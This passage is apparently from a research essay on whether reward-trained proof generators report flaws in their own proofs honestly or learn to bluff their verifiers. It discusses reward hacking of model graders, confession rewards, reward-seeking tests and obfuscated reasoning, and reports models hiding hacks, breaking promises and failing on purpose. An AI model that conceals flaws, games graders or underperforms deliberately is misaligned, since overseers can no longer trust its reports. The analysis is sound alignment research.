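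The generator doesn't have the verifier's score when it writes its verdict. Suppose it knows of a fatal gap that the verifier misses with probability *f*, and let *m* be the average meta-verifier score for the admission. The earlier threshold for an uncertain generator then applies, with *f* as the chance of acceptance and full marks for a clean critique. The proof earns the same either way, while admitting the gap adds 0.24m(1 − f) on average and claiming success adds 0.24f. Admission therefore pays when

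m(1 − f) > f, or f < m / (1 + m)

With *m* = 0.8, the limit is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, so claiming success earns more if the verifier misses this kind of gap more often than that. A verdict of 0.5 never earns more than the better of the two options, provided its critique scores no higher than *m*.

In this case the generator is certain that the proof fails, but this affects the best verdict only by changing the score the generator should expect. If it is also certain that the verifier will miss the gap, the reward is higher for calling the proof correct than for reporting the gap.

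A similar calculation applies to a proof that the generator can correctly identify as sound. If the verifier rejects it with probability *g*, and reporting an invented flaw gets an average meta-verifier score of *n*, reporting the proof as sound has the higher expected reward when 1 − g > gn. With n = 0.5, this holds as long as the verifier rejects fewer than two thirds of such proofs. The meta-verifier therefore protects the incentive for accurate self-assessment better when a proof is sound than when it has a real gap.

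Even if the verifier's average miss rate is below the limit, the generator may still conceal some gaps, because it may learn which ones the verifier tends to miss. Suppose the verifier misses 10% of calculation errors and 60% of skipped cases, and the two are equally common. The average miss rate is then 35%, so with m = 0.8 the generator does best to admit both if it can't tell the two kinds of gap apart. If it can, it gets more reward by admitting only the calculation errors.

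### How often proof verifiers err

Shao and colleagues don't publish a false-pass rate for their verifier, but other studies give a rough idea of *f*. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models as verifiers on 888 machine-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts had read each proof in full and marked it invalid if it contained a fatal error. A grader with access to the experts' notes also checked whether each model adequately explained its verdict.

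| Model as verifier | False passes | False alarms | Flawed proofs rejected with an adequate explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 26.7% | 21.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 35.0% |

With m = 0.8, admitting an average gap would increase the generator's reward if the verifier were GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GLM-5.2, but not if it were Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8. A value of 0.8 is plausible, given how often the verifiers' rejections had a sound basis. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs and adequately explained the flaw in 55.1% of all flawed proofs, so about three quarters of its rejections were sound, compared with 79% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A generator that already knows where its gap is might do better.

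These error rates are probably higher than those for ordinary training proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept only hard-to-judge proofs, which a smaller model judged inconsistently across repeated readings. But plausible flawed proofs are also the ones where a generator would gain most from bluffing.

Specialised training makes verifiers considerably more accurate. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier on expert annotations and accepted a proof only if the verifier approved it in all eight independent readings. On 94 proofs kept out of training, false passes fell from 48.4% for the original model to 15.0%, and false alarms fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. GPT-5.5 had 20.0% false passes and 36.8% false alarms on the same proofs. Requiring eight approvals instead of one accounted for 8 percentage points of the drop in false passes.

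A reader of accepted proofs needs a different figure, the share that are wrong. For *LemmaBench* (2026), mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs of research-level lemmas after a model judge had accepted them. Between 17% and 33% of the proofs failed this review, depending on which model had written them, though the sample for each model was only 10 to 20 proofs.

### The same problem in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge"

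*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this ambiguity in a more general setting. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan, and the system chooses plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans would tamper with a camera or replace the diamond with a fake. The predictor has to represent the tampering to predict the footage correctly, but people watching the footage can't see it. The developers therefore add a "reporter", which has access to the predictor's internal calculations and learns to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

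People can provide reliable training answers only for situations they understand, and two different reporters would fit those answers. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and the planned actions, and answers with that. Their answers match wherever people judge correctly but differ when the tampering is invisible. For a proof generator, the direct translator corresponds to honest reporting and the human simulator to predicting the grader, with the verifier in place of the person.

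Christiano and colleagues point out that mislabelled examples favour the simulator, because it reproduces the labellers' mistakes. They mostly set such examples aside, since the ambiguity remains even if every label is right. But proof training data includes such examples. Whenever the grader passes a proof despite a gap the generator knows about, the generator gets a higher reward for predicting the grader than for being honest about the gap.

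Proofs are an easier case than the vault example in another respect. In the vault, people have to infer what happened to the diamond from the footage and a sequence of actions that may be too complicated for them to follow. A verifier has the whole proof, so any gap it misses is still in the text, where a better verifier could find it. The information that only the generator has is mostly its earlier reasoning, such as three failed attempts to prove a step that it then describes as routine in the proof.

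Christiano and colleagues look for worst cases by having one person propose a way to train an honest reporter and another describe a situation in which that training would produce a simulator instead. These counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not how often it would, so the main responses to the problem need testing on proofs.

### Is honesty simpler to learn?

Training that favours simple solutions might favour honesty, because a direct translator only has to express what the predictor already represents, while a human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues reply that translation could become the harder task if the predictor's concepts were very different from human ones. They also consider penalising long computations, because a translator can reuse results the predictor has already computed. They find this more promising, but it fails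 if simulating a person takes little enough computation.

In DeepSeek's system, the generator needs very little extra learning to simulate the grader, because it starts as a copy of the verifier and can already read a proof and produce roughly the verifier's score. Shao and colleagues describe their aim as teaching generators to "evaluate proofs as the verifier does". The usual argument from simplicity therefore gives little reason to expect honesty here.

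A better version of the argument is that when a generator reads its own proof as a verifier would, it is usually searching sincerely for flaws. Reporting the result is then honest unless the generator also knows of a gap that such a reading would miss. Always reporting known gaps earns most of the available reward, and learning exceptions adds little. In the example with 100 proofs, a perfect grader predictor earns at most 0.24 × 16/100, or about 0.04, more per response than a perfectly honest generator. Such a small gain could slow the generator in learning exceptions, but nothing in the reward discourages it from learning them.

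Another proposal is to compare a reporter's answers across related cases. For proofs, a developer could take two versions of an argument with the same gap, one that shows the gap openly and one that hides it behind "it is easy to see". A generator that reports the gap only in the open version may be predicting its grader. Christiano and colleagues object that a simulator could also learn to appear consistent, although this might require much more computation.

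Researchers have also proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a simulator that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that all fit the footage. Its answers vary without being honest. A proof generator could likewise vary the minor complaints in its critiques without mentioning the gap that matters.

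### Can a generator learn where its verifier errs?

If a generator can't tell which gaps the verifier will miss, it has to rely on the average miss rate. With a good verifier, that rate is low enough that admitting a gap earns more expected reward than hiding it. Some evidence suggests that model graders are hard to predict. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which uses copies of one model to write and grade competition proofs, reports that a grader often can't tell how serious a gap is. A new idea can lower a proof's score because the grader notices the new difficulties it brings.

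But the same study found that proofs can settle into a form that contains errors the grader misses. The researchers think this happens because the solver keeps revising in response to the grader's comments. The solver was not trained between attempts, so repeated revision alone can produce such proofs.

Verifiers also make systematic errors. In Kong and colleagues' test, 88% of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted had reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps and circular arguments, or structural errors, such as incomplete arguments. The share was 84% for the weaker model they analysed. Of GPT-5.5's 95 false alarms, 94 came from treating minor matters as serious errors. These categories are broad, and a generator would need finer ones to predict individual scores.

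A generator related to its verifier may not need to learn much about these errors, because it already shares some of the verifier's biases. Dash and colleagues gave these shared biases as one reason for the always-yes collapse. Both models are then more likely to miss the flaws typical of the generator's proofs. A shared origin therefore makes honest mistakes more common, but its effect on bluffing is uncertain.

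Reinforcement learning doesn't require an explicit prediction either. If the generator sometimes leaves a particular gap unmentioned and the verifier usually accepts the proof, GRPO makes the omission more likely. Over time the generator would behave as if it were predicting the verifier's mistakes, even if nothing in it represents a grader.

### Does training exploit errors in model graders?

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's progress comes from a grader's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric listing the criteria for a good answer, and a model grader decided which criteria each answer met. Three stronger models graded the same answers as a check, but their grades did not affect training.

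Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit and calculated what share of these gains, weighted by importance, all three stronger models rejected.

| Training grader | Field | Agreement with the stronger models before training | Wrongly credited share of new gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
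| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

This would have been hard to predict from the weak grader's initial error rate. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only 10.3% of all criteria. By the end of training, about two thirds of the gains in each new round were wrongly credited. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving.

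In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the grader accepted something the answer left unstated. A proof verifier that fills in a missing step would make the same kind of error. The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but the kinds of mistakes occurred in nearly the same proportions, so a better grader seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that one model, as it trained with rubric rewards, increasingly claimed that its responses met the criteria, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the question asked for. The grader could give these responses high scores. DeepSeek's agreement reward should discourage such claims when the verifier notices the omission and reinforce them when it doesn't.

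The direction of a grader's errors matters as well as their number. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. A program could compute exactly which reasons mattered. One lenient verifier checked only that the cited reasons were enough to explain the decision, so the model learned to add irrelevant ones. The verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true quality of explanations on 96 new cases fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with a reward based on the exact computation instead raised true quality to 0.871.

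In the main set of runs, lenient verifiers did more damage than strict ones with a similar rate of ranking errors. Later runs reproduced the direction of this effect but not its size. For proofs, this suggests that a developer should worry more about false passes than false alarms, as the payoffs also imply.

### Is a stronger verifier enough?

A verifier that makes fewer errors leaves fewer cases in which an honest report differs from a prediction of the grader's verdict. It also moves more kinds of gap below the 44% limit, where admitting them earns more reward than hiding them. This reply has the best experimental support of the three. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, the better grader kept exploitation low and stable.

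A verifier's overall accuracy is still an incomplete guide to how often training will exploit it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) compared two judges and found that training exploited the more accurate one more often, because it more readily accepted the bad answers the model tended to produce. A developer therefore needs to measure how often a proof verifier passes the generator's own flawed proofs, separately for each kind of gap.

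As the generator learns to avoid obvious flaws, its remaining errors also become subtler, so *f* can rise for those errors even if the verifier stays the same. DeepSeek retrains its verifier because new proofs contain errors that the old one may miss. Experts can't easily check whether automatic labelling keeps up, because the training record doesn't show its mistakes. NVIDIA's overestimated score at the 2026 IMO suggests that even judges from several companies can miss the same errors.

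### Experiments that could separate the two

The most direct test compares the generator's self-verdicts with expert grades on proofs that the verifier misgrades. The generator writes proofs and gives a verdict on each, the verifier scores them, and experts grade them without seeing the verdicts or scores. If the generator reports real gaps that the verifier misses, and marks sound proofs as correct when the verifier rejects them, its verdicts are based on its own information about the proofs rather than a prediction of the verifier's score.

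Agreement with a wrong score needs more care, because it could be an honest mistake. The researchers would have to establish whether the generator had identified the gap when it claimed success. They could check whether its reasoning before the proof mentions the gap, or show it the doubtful step alone in a new conversation. If the earlier reasoning mentions the gap, that would be strong evidence of a bluff. If the generator recognises the gap only in the new conversation, the evidence is weaker, because it may not have looked for the gap while writing.

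The amount of expert grading needed is manageable. If 60% of the generator's proofs are flawed, and the verifier passes 15% of flawed proofs and rejects 20% of sound ones, then out of 100 proofs it accepts 32 sound ones and 9 flawed ones. Experts would have to grade about 460 accepted proofs to find 100 flawed ones. Each proof would also need more than one grader. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts graded 48 olympiad solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark to only 58%, though they were within one point on 85%. They still agreed with each other better than any of the 20 models in the study agreed with the human grades.

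False passes are easier to collect from false statements. In the tests by Dekoninck and colleagues, the grader only has to classify what a response claims about such a statement, and it agreed with a human on 95 of 100 responses. A developer could run its training verifier on proofs of false statements and keep the ones it accepts. Each of these is certain to be a false pass, and no expert has to find the error. If the generator calls the statement false in a separate conversation but gives its own proof a 1, it probably had the information it needed to score the proof lower.

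DeepSeek came closest to the expert test when specialists graded the best proofs from its large search. However, Shao and colleagues don't report how the generator rated its own proofs when the verifier misjudged them. Dekoninck and colleagues have tested finished models, including DeepSeek V4.1, but didn't compare the models' claims with scores from the verifiers used to train them.

In another experiment, researchers could train two copies of a generator, each with a verifier that has a different blind spot chosen in advance. One verifier might ignore a missing base case in a proof by induction, and the other a missing proof of uniqueness. Each copy then assesses proofs with both kinds of gap. If each stops reporting the gap that its own verifier ignores, training has taught it to follow the grader. To rule out a loss of skill, the researchers should also ask each copy to find the same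 gaps in isolated arguments, without scoring the answers.

This experiment would show whether honesty erodes and how quickly. When the verifier always misses a gap, f is 1 and the reward always favours a bluff. The researchers could change the miss rate in steps and check whether generators start to conceal gaps near the calculated limit of m/(1 + m). Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a proof generator.

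Probes could help show what information the generator had. Bottman and Oblomkov's probe could still separate true from false in models that had collapsed into bluffing, but those models judged logic puzzles. For proofs, researchers would fit one probe to experts' grades and another to the verifier's scores, then apply both to proofs on which experts and the verifier disagree. If the expert probe detects a flaw in a proof to which the generator gives a verdict of 1, the generator contained information that it didn't report. Researchers must fit the expert probe without the verifier's labels, or it would learn to detect what the verifier accepts. Even a well-fitted probe can find information that the generator never used.

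Apollo Research and OpenAI have developed a test that changes a model's beliefs about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They write that when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, such a model behaves just like one that pursues the intended goal. Their test therefore creates a conflict between the behaviour the grader rewards and the intended behaviour.

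They take two copies of a model and train each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. One set of documents describes a grader that rewards a certain behaviour and a developer who prefers the opposite. The other set reverses the two preferences. If *G* is how often the model shows the behaviour when the grader wants it and the developer doesn't, and *D* is how often it does so when the developer wants it and the grader doesn't, then

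grader gap = G − D

A positive gap between the copies of the model means that the model follows the grader. The test needs more than one copy because the training documents might make a behaviour more common just by mentioning it often. Teaching the belief through training, rather than stating it in the prompt, makes the model less likely to recognise that it is being tested.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capability, with no safety training. In one task, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish its work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during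 training.

The blog post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) first validates its method on three models, each trained to please a known party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model sided with the party it had learned to please. The average grader gap also rose from 33 to 86 points in a version of GPT-OSS-120B that another group had trained to exploit its rewards. These results are good evidence that the test measures sensitivity to a grader.

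Reading a model's reasoning instead would be less reliable. In the team's tests, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of their responses but acted to satisfy it in 39–42%. For DeepSeek's generator, mentions of grading would be even less informative, because its prompt contains the grading criteria.

Højmark and colleagues used coding and honesty tasks, and nobody appears to have run the test on a proof generator. A version for proofs could measure how often the self-analysis flags a lemma that the proof uses without proving. One copy of the generator would learn that the verifier rewards such warnings and that mathematicians find them unnecessary, and the other would learn the reverse. If the first copy flagged 90% of unproved lemmas and the second flagged 40%, the grader gap would be 50 percentage points. If the generator is honest, both copies should flag them about equally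 often, or lean towards what they have learned mathematicians want.

A gap near zero would not prove that the generator is honest. The test detects a model that acts on beliefs about its grader, but a generator that began as a copy of its verifier may have learned the verifier's blind spots as habits. Training would then have taught it not to report certain gaps in its proofs, and changing its beliefs about the verifier would not change its self-assessments. The experiment with two different verifiers could detect such habits because it changes what the grader actually rewards.

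## Would a separate reward for honesty work better?

DeepSeek's generator loses reward when it reports a gap that the verifier misses. OpenAI has tried a method that avoids this by rewarding a model separately for its answer and for its "confession", an account of that answer. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain how the method works and why they expect the confessions to be honest.

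The model first answers a request as usual. After a second prompt, it writes a report in a fixed format. The report lists the objectives that a good answer should have met, explains whether the model's answer met each one, and lists any uncertainties and judgement calls. Another language model acts as judge. It reads the request, the answer and the report, and scores the report only for honesty. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. Unlike a person who turns themselves in, the model keeps any reward that its misbehaviour earned.

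According to the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter, OpenAI's researchers used this method in a quarter of GPT-5's training episodes. In those episodes, GPT-5 performed a task and then confessed, and the researchers trained it on the accuracy of the confession instead of its performance on the task.

### How confessions differ from DeepSeek's reward

| | DeepSeekMath-V2 | Confessions |
|---|---|---|
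| Can an admission lower the reward? | It can't lower the 0.76 for the proof, but it can cost the 0.24 for agreement | It can't lower the reward for the answer |
| Do the two parts share credit? | Yes, one reward covers the whole response | No, each part has its own reward |
| What does the report have to match? | The verifier's score for the proof | The judge's own reading of the answer |
| Does the grader read the admission before deciding? | The verifier doesn't, though the meta-verifier does | Yes |

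Both designs protect the main reward, but a confession judge can use the report to find a gap, while DeepSeek's verifier gets no such help from the self-analysis. If the report states that step 4 assumes what it should prove, the judge can check that step directly. DeepSeek's meta-verifier could do the same, but it can't change the verifier's score.

The confession judge works without correct labels. Barak and colleagues consider this an advantage because they can add confessions to any training task, not only tasks designed to tempt a model into cheating. Judging without labels would also suit proofs, which have no answer key. But the judge can be wrong about the report, just as a verifier can be wrong about a proof.

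Crediting the proof and the report separately removes the incentive to write proofs that are easy to judge. It may be easy to report honestly on an obviously broken proof, but the reward for doing so reinforces only the report. When Damani and colleagues applied their calibration reward only to the tokens of the uncertainty analysis and the stated confidence, their model stopped giving up on purpose.

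### Why admitting a fault may be the easiest option

A model that learns to fool the grader of its answers might also learn to fool the judge of its confessions. Barak and colleagues accept that the judge is fallible, but argue that honesty will still be the easiest way to earn the confession reward.

In their example, the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of passing it by a trick. The trick earns more reward on the task on average, so training favours it. In the confession, the model could deny the trick and again deceive the judge half the time, or it could admit the trick and point to it in the code. If the judge confirms such admissions more than half the time, honesty earns more reward in the confession.

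They give two reasons why admissions should succeed more often than denials. A model that cheated deliberately can show how it did so, which is much easier than solving the original problem. The judge's job is also easier, because it can check one named fault instead of searching the whole answer for faults. Misbehaviour should be easier to prove the more blatant and deliberate it is.

### A confession reward for proofs

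Nobody appears to have trained a proof generator this way, but the design would be straightforward:

1. The generator writes a proof, and the verifier gives it the score s. This score trains only the generator's proof writing.
2. A fixed message asks for a report. The generator lists what the proof has to establish, including each lemma and case, and explains whether the proof establishes it. It also lists any steps it is unsure about.
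3. A judge reads the problem, the proof and the report, and scores the report for honesty. Both missed gaps and invented gaps lower this score.
4. The honesty score trains only the generator's reporting. The proof keeps its score s, whatever the judge has learned from the report.

In an honest report on the flawed proof that 6 divides n³ − n, the model would write that the proof establishes divisibility by 2 but checks divisibility by 3 for only four values of n. If the verifier had wrongly given the proof a 1, then with a separate honesty reward the proof would keep that score and the report could also earn full reward. Under DeepSeek's formula, the same admission reduces the total from 1.00 to 0.76.

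The incentive to be honest depends on two probabilities. Suppose the generator knows of a fatal gap. Let *v* be the probability that the judge confirms the gap when the report names it, and *u* the probability that the judge accepts a report that hides it. If a confirmed or accepted report earns 1 and any other report earns 0, admitting the gap earns more when

v > u

Under DeepSeek's reward, the condition was m(1 − f) > f, where *f* is the verifier's miss rate and *m* is the average score for the critique. With a confession reward, the factor 1 − f drops out because the judge doesn't have to find the gap on its own.

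The table compares the average rewards for self-assessment before weighting. It assumes graders confirm 80% of true admissions in both designs (m = v = 0.8) and a judge misses a hidden gap as often as a verifier does (u = f).

| Chance that the grader misses a hidden gap | DeepSeek: admit | DeepSeek: hide | Confession: admit | Confession: hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
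| 60% | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Under DeepSeek's reward, admitting a gap earns more than hiding it up to a miss rate of 44%. The confession reward raises that limit to 80%, so at a miss rate of 60%, admitting the gap earns more only under the confession reward. Above 80%, hiding the gap earns more under both rewards.

A judge that reads the report can also be misled by it. A generator that invents a fatal flaw in a proof the verifier has accepted earns no agreement reward under DeepSeek's formula, however persuasive the flaw sounds, but it earns full marks under a confession reward if the judge believes the flaw is real. Inventing a flaw earns more than honesty only if it convinces the judge more often than an honest report does. In tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rejected 21.1% of sound proofs. If a judge disputed honest reports on sound proofs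 equally often, those reports would earn 0.79 on average, and an invented flaw would have to convince the judge more than 79% of the time to earn more.

DeepSeek could get part of the benefit with a smaller change. When the meta-verifier confirms a fatal flaw in an accepted proof, DeepSeek could treat the verifier's score as 0 for the agreement reward and leave the reward for the proof unchanged. The limit on the miss rate would again rise from 0.44 to 0.80. But if the proof and the self-assessment still shared one reward, a flawed proof with an honest admission would earn 1.00, as much as a sound proof that the generator recognises as sound. DeepSeek would therefore also need to credit the proof and the self-assessment separately.

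### The word-count experiment

To test their argument, Barak and colleagues trained a model with a deliberately weak judge. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. In one task, the model had to write a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, alternating between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which helped it fool the judge.

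The judge had recognised about half of the failed answers at the start of training, and it recognised fewer as the model learned the trick. The same weak judge scored the confessions, but they kept improving until the model admitted nearly all its failures. In its confession about the chef's letter, the model reported that it had described the sport as requested, but that the sentences weren't the required lengths, despite their labels.

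The result supports the central claim that a judge can be too weak to grade an answer and still strong enough to check an admission. It is less clear how much the confession reward contributed, because the researchers didn't run the same training without it. In a later online discussion, they predicted that confession accuracy would have stayed flat without the reward. A critic thought it might have improved anyway, because models in unpublished coding experiments had not become more secretive about their tricks as they learned them.

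Word counts also suit the method unusually well, because anyone who doubts a count can check it in seconds. A report that names a false step in a proof may be about as easy to check, but a report that a lemma needs a stronger hypothesis may require the judge to find a counterexample.

### When the model doesn't know about the gap

A model can confess only what it has noticed. Barak and colleagues found that confessions fail more often when the model misunderstood the task than when it misbehaved on purpose. The ML Safety Newsletter reports that all of GPT-5's observed failures to confess came from confusion rather than deliberate concealment.

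This is reassuring about GPT-5's honesty, but it limits what the method can do for proofs. A generator that skips a case usually isn't trying to deceive anyone, and if the gap is subtle, it has probably overlooked it. If it overlooks the gap again when it writes the report, the report will be honest but false. Stronger incentives for honesty help with this only by encouraging the generator to check more carefully.

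An independent replication on Qwen3-8B suggests that checking is the main difficulty. It used the same kind of word-count task, with a smaller model grading the answers. A program counted the words to reward the confessions, so the confession reward was exact. The model never discovered the labelling trick by itself, so the prompt had to ask for a label after each sentence. The model then mostly wrote the number it had been asked for, whatever the true length. It did this in 95% of test cases at the start and 81% after 100 training steps, and it met the word counts exactly in at most 10%. Its confessions nevertheless became more truthful.

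In a further test, the confession prompt included an instruction to number every word before reporting. Most of the false confessions then disappeared in models of several sizes. Larger models also counted more often without the instruction. Most of the false confessions therefore seem to have come from a failure to check, although the instruction might also make a model more candid by suggesting that its reader can count.

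The replication also tested confessions under pressure. The model still confessed honestly when the system prompt warned that failed answers would count against it. But when the prompt ordered it to claim full success in every case, it admitted only about 3% of its failures.

For a proof, the equivalent of numbering each word would be naming the earlier line or theorem that justifies each step. This should expose the gap in the proof about n³ − n, because nothing in the proof supports the claim for every n. It would help less when the generator cites a theorem and wrongly believes its conditions hold, because the generator can then complete the whole checklist without noticing a problem.

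Thoroughness may also explain much of what confession training achieved at OpenAI. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training on tests unlike the training tasks. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that its answer failed an objective because of the misbehaviour, and less likely to say it was unsure. When it had not misbehaved, training changed little. The researchers later examined failed confessions from before training and found no deliberate omissions there either. Since training had little concealment to remove on these tests, the gain may come mostly from more careful reports.

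Results got worse on one test, in which the model was told that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment. This gave it a reason to fail deliberately. After training, the model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the threshold. A proof generator might similarly report that a lemma is unproved without mentioning that it tried three times to prove it. A reader mainly needs to know that the lemma is unproved, so this weakness matters less for proofs than for investigating a model's motives.

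Related experiments at Anthropic had mixed results for a separate channel. The researchers tested models under pressure to lie, including some they had trained to lie about particular facts. Training on honest reports about other matters raised the models' average honesty rate across five tests from 27% to 52%. The researchers then tried reserving a special block of the response for honest statements. They trained the model to write in a distinctive style inside the block, and even to lie outside it about the same questions it answered truthfully inside. None of this worked better than training the model's ordinary answers to be honest and then asking for the special block.

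This suggests a developer shouldn't expect much from the confession format alone. It is weaker evidence about separate rewards in reinforcement learning, because those change what the generator gains by bluffing.

### Faults that the judge can't find

Critics of the post pointed out that its main argument doesn't cover a model that writes "this is fine" about an answer with a subtle fault. The judge can easily check a fault that the model names, but to refute "this is fine" it has to search the whole answer, which is as hard as grading it. The model could then learn to report what a reader would conclude from the answer, which is the problem Christiano and colleagues had raised in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

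Barak replied that a model might well learn this if it could predict perfectly which false statements the judge would accept. If it can't, an admission is safer, because the model can supply evidence and the judge is very likely to believe it. A judge with more computing time than the model would make denials even riskier.

One critic answered with an example in which hiding a fault earns more reward than admitting it. Suppose the judge has a 0.1% chance of detecting a subtle fault by itself, and a 5% chance of misreading an honest explanation of the fault and marking the report as inaccurate. Then the judge misses the hidden fault with probability *u* = 0.999 and confirms the admitted one with probability *v* = 0.95. Hiding the fault earns more whenever *u* is greater than *v*. Uncertainty about the judge doesn't change this, because the probabilities already include it.

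The same critic pointed out that a report can list several small, real faults and still mislead by leaving out the serious one. For example, a proof generator could report an undefined symbol and a missing trivial case but not a circular argument. If the judge doesn't notice the omission, the report appears candid and complete.

The critic's remedy is a bonus for the worst fault that the report accurately describes. Suppose a confirmed admission earns 1 plus a bonus B. In the example above, honesty earns more when

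0.95 × (1 + B) > 0.999

A bonus of about 0.05 is enough. If the judge understood the explanation only 20% of the time, the bonus B would have to be about 4, and a generator could then get a large reward by inventing serious faults that the judge occasionally accepted. The bonus must also be credited separately from the proof. Otherwise, the generator would gain by writing proofs with serious faults and then reporting them.

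Barak wrote that the team was working on a related solution, which would heavily penalize leaving any tampering or judgement call out of the confession. He also noted that a model can raise an issue without knowing how to resolve it. For example, the right answer in a difficult case under a safety policy may be unclear, but the confession should still mention the difficulty.

This may be the most useful idea for proofs. When a proof says "clearly", the generator would only have to list the step as unjustified, without deciding whether it hides a real gap, and the judge could easily confirm that the proof doesn't justify it. Under DeepSeek's reward, a generator that suspects a problem but can't locate a flaw gains nothing by reporting its doubt. Every prose proof leaves out routine steps, so the judge would still need a standard for which omissions the list should include.

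Another suggestion in the discussion was to train on cases where the developer has deliberately introduced the fault and so knows what an honest report should contain. This is easy to do with proofs, because a developer can delete a necessary step from a sound one. The training would reward the generator for reporting gaps that the judge could not have found unaided. Critics replied that the habit of reporting gaps might not extend to other faults, or that a capable model might recognise the deliberate cases.

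A generator may also assess its own proofs differently from proofs that someone has altered. Barak and colleagues point out that a model writing a confession can still draw on the internal processing behind its answer, including parts it never wrote down. They don't yet know how much this improves confessions. If access to that processing helps a lot, training on altered proofs would miss much of the benefit.

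### What happens when training penalises openness

A model's written reasoning can also reveal faults, and Barak and colleagues see it as a complement to confessions. A confession covers only the questions in its format, whereas the reasoning can expose problems nobody thought to ask about. In their first comparison, monitoring models often did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, partly because many tests measured the influence of hints and biases, which confessions aren't designed to report.

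Reasoning is useful for this only while the model has no incentive to censor it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally also applied to the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

| Change over the training run | Result |
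|---|---|
| Frequency of words related to hacking | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The reasoning looked much cleaner while the solutions got worse. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start of training became 126 by the end, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. That is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less often, though it comes from one small run and one comparison. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

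The penalty in this run had the opposite effect to the one intended for a confession reward, because mentioning a shortcut lowered the model's reward, just as admitting a gap inside the proof does when only the proof is rewarded.

A developer could easily recreate the problem by lowering a proof's score when the generator confesses to a flaw in it. This would be tempting when the proof has been accepted and the confession confirmed, because training would otherwise reinforce a flawed argument. But the generator could then lose its whole reward for a proof each time it admitted a flaw, and it would learn to stop admitting them. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions may become less effective if developers use them to train away bad behaviour.

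A safer option is to leave the score unchanged and use the confirmed gap in the next round of verifier training. The new verifier would then reject later proofs with the same kind of gap whether or not the generator reports it, so reporting the gap would still carry no penalty.
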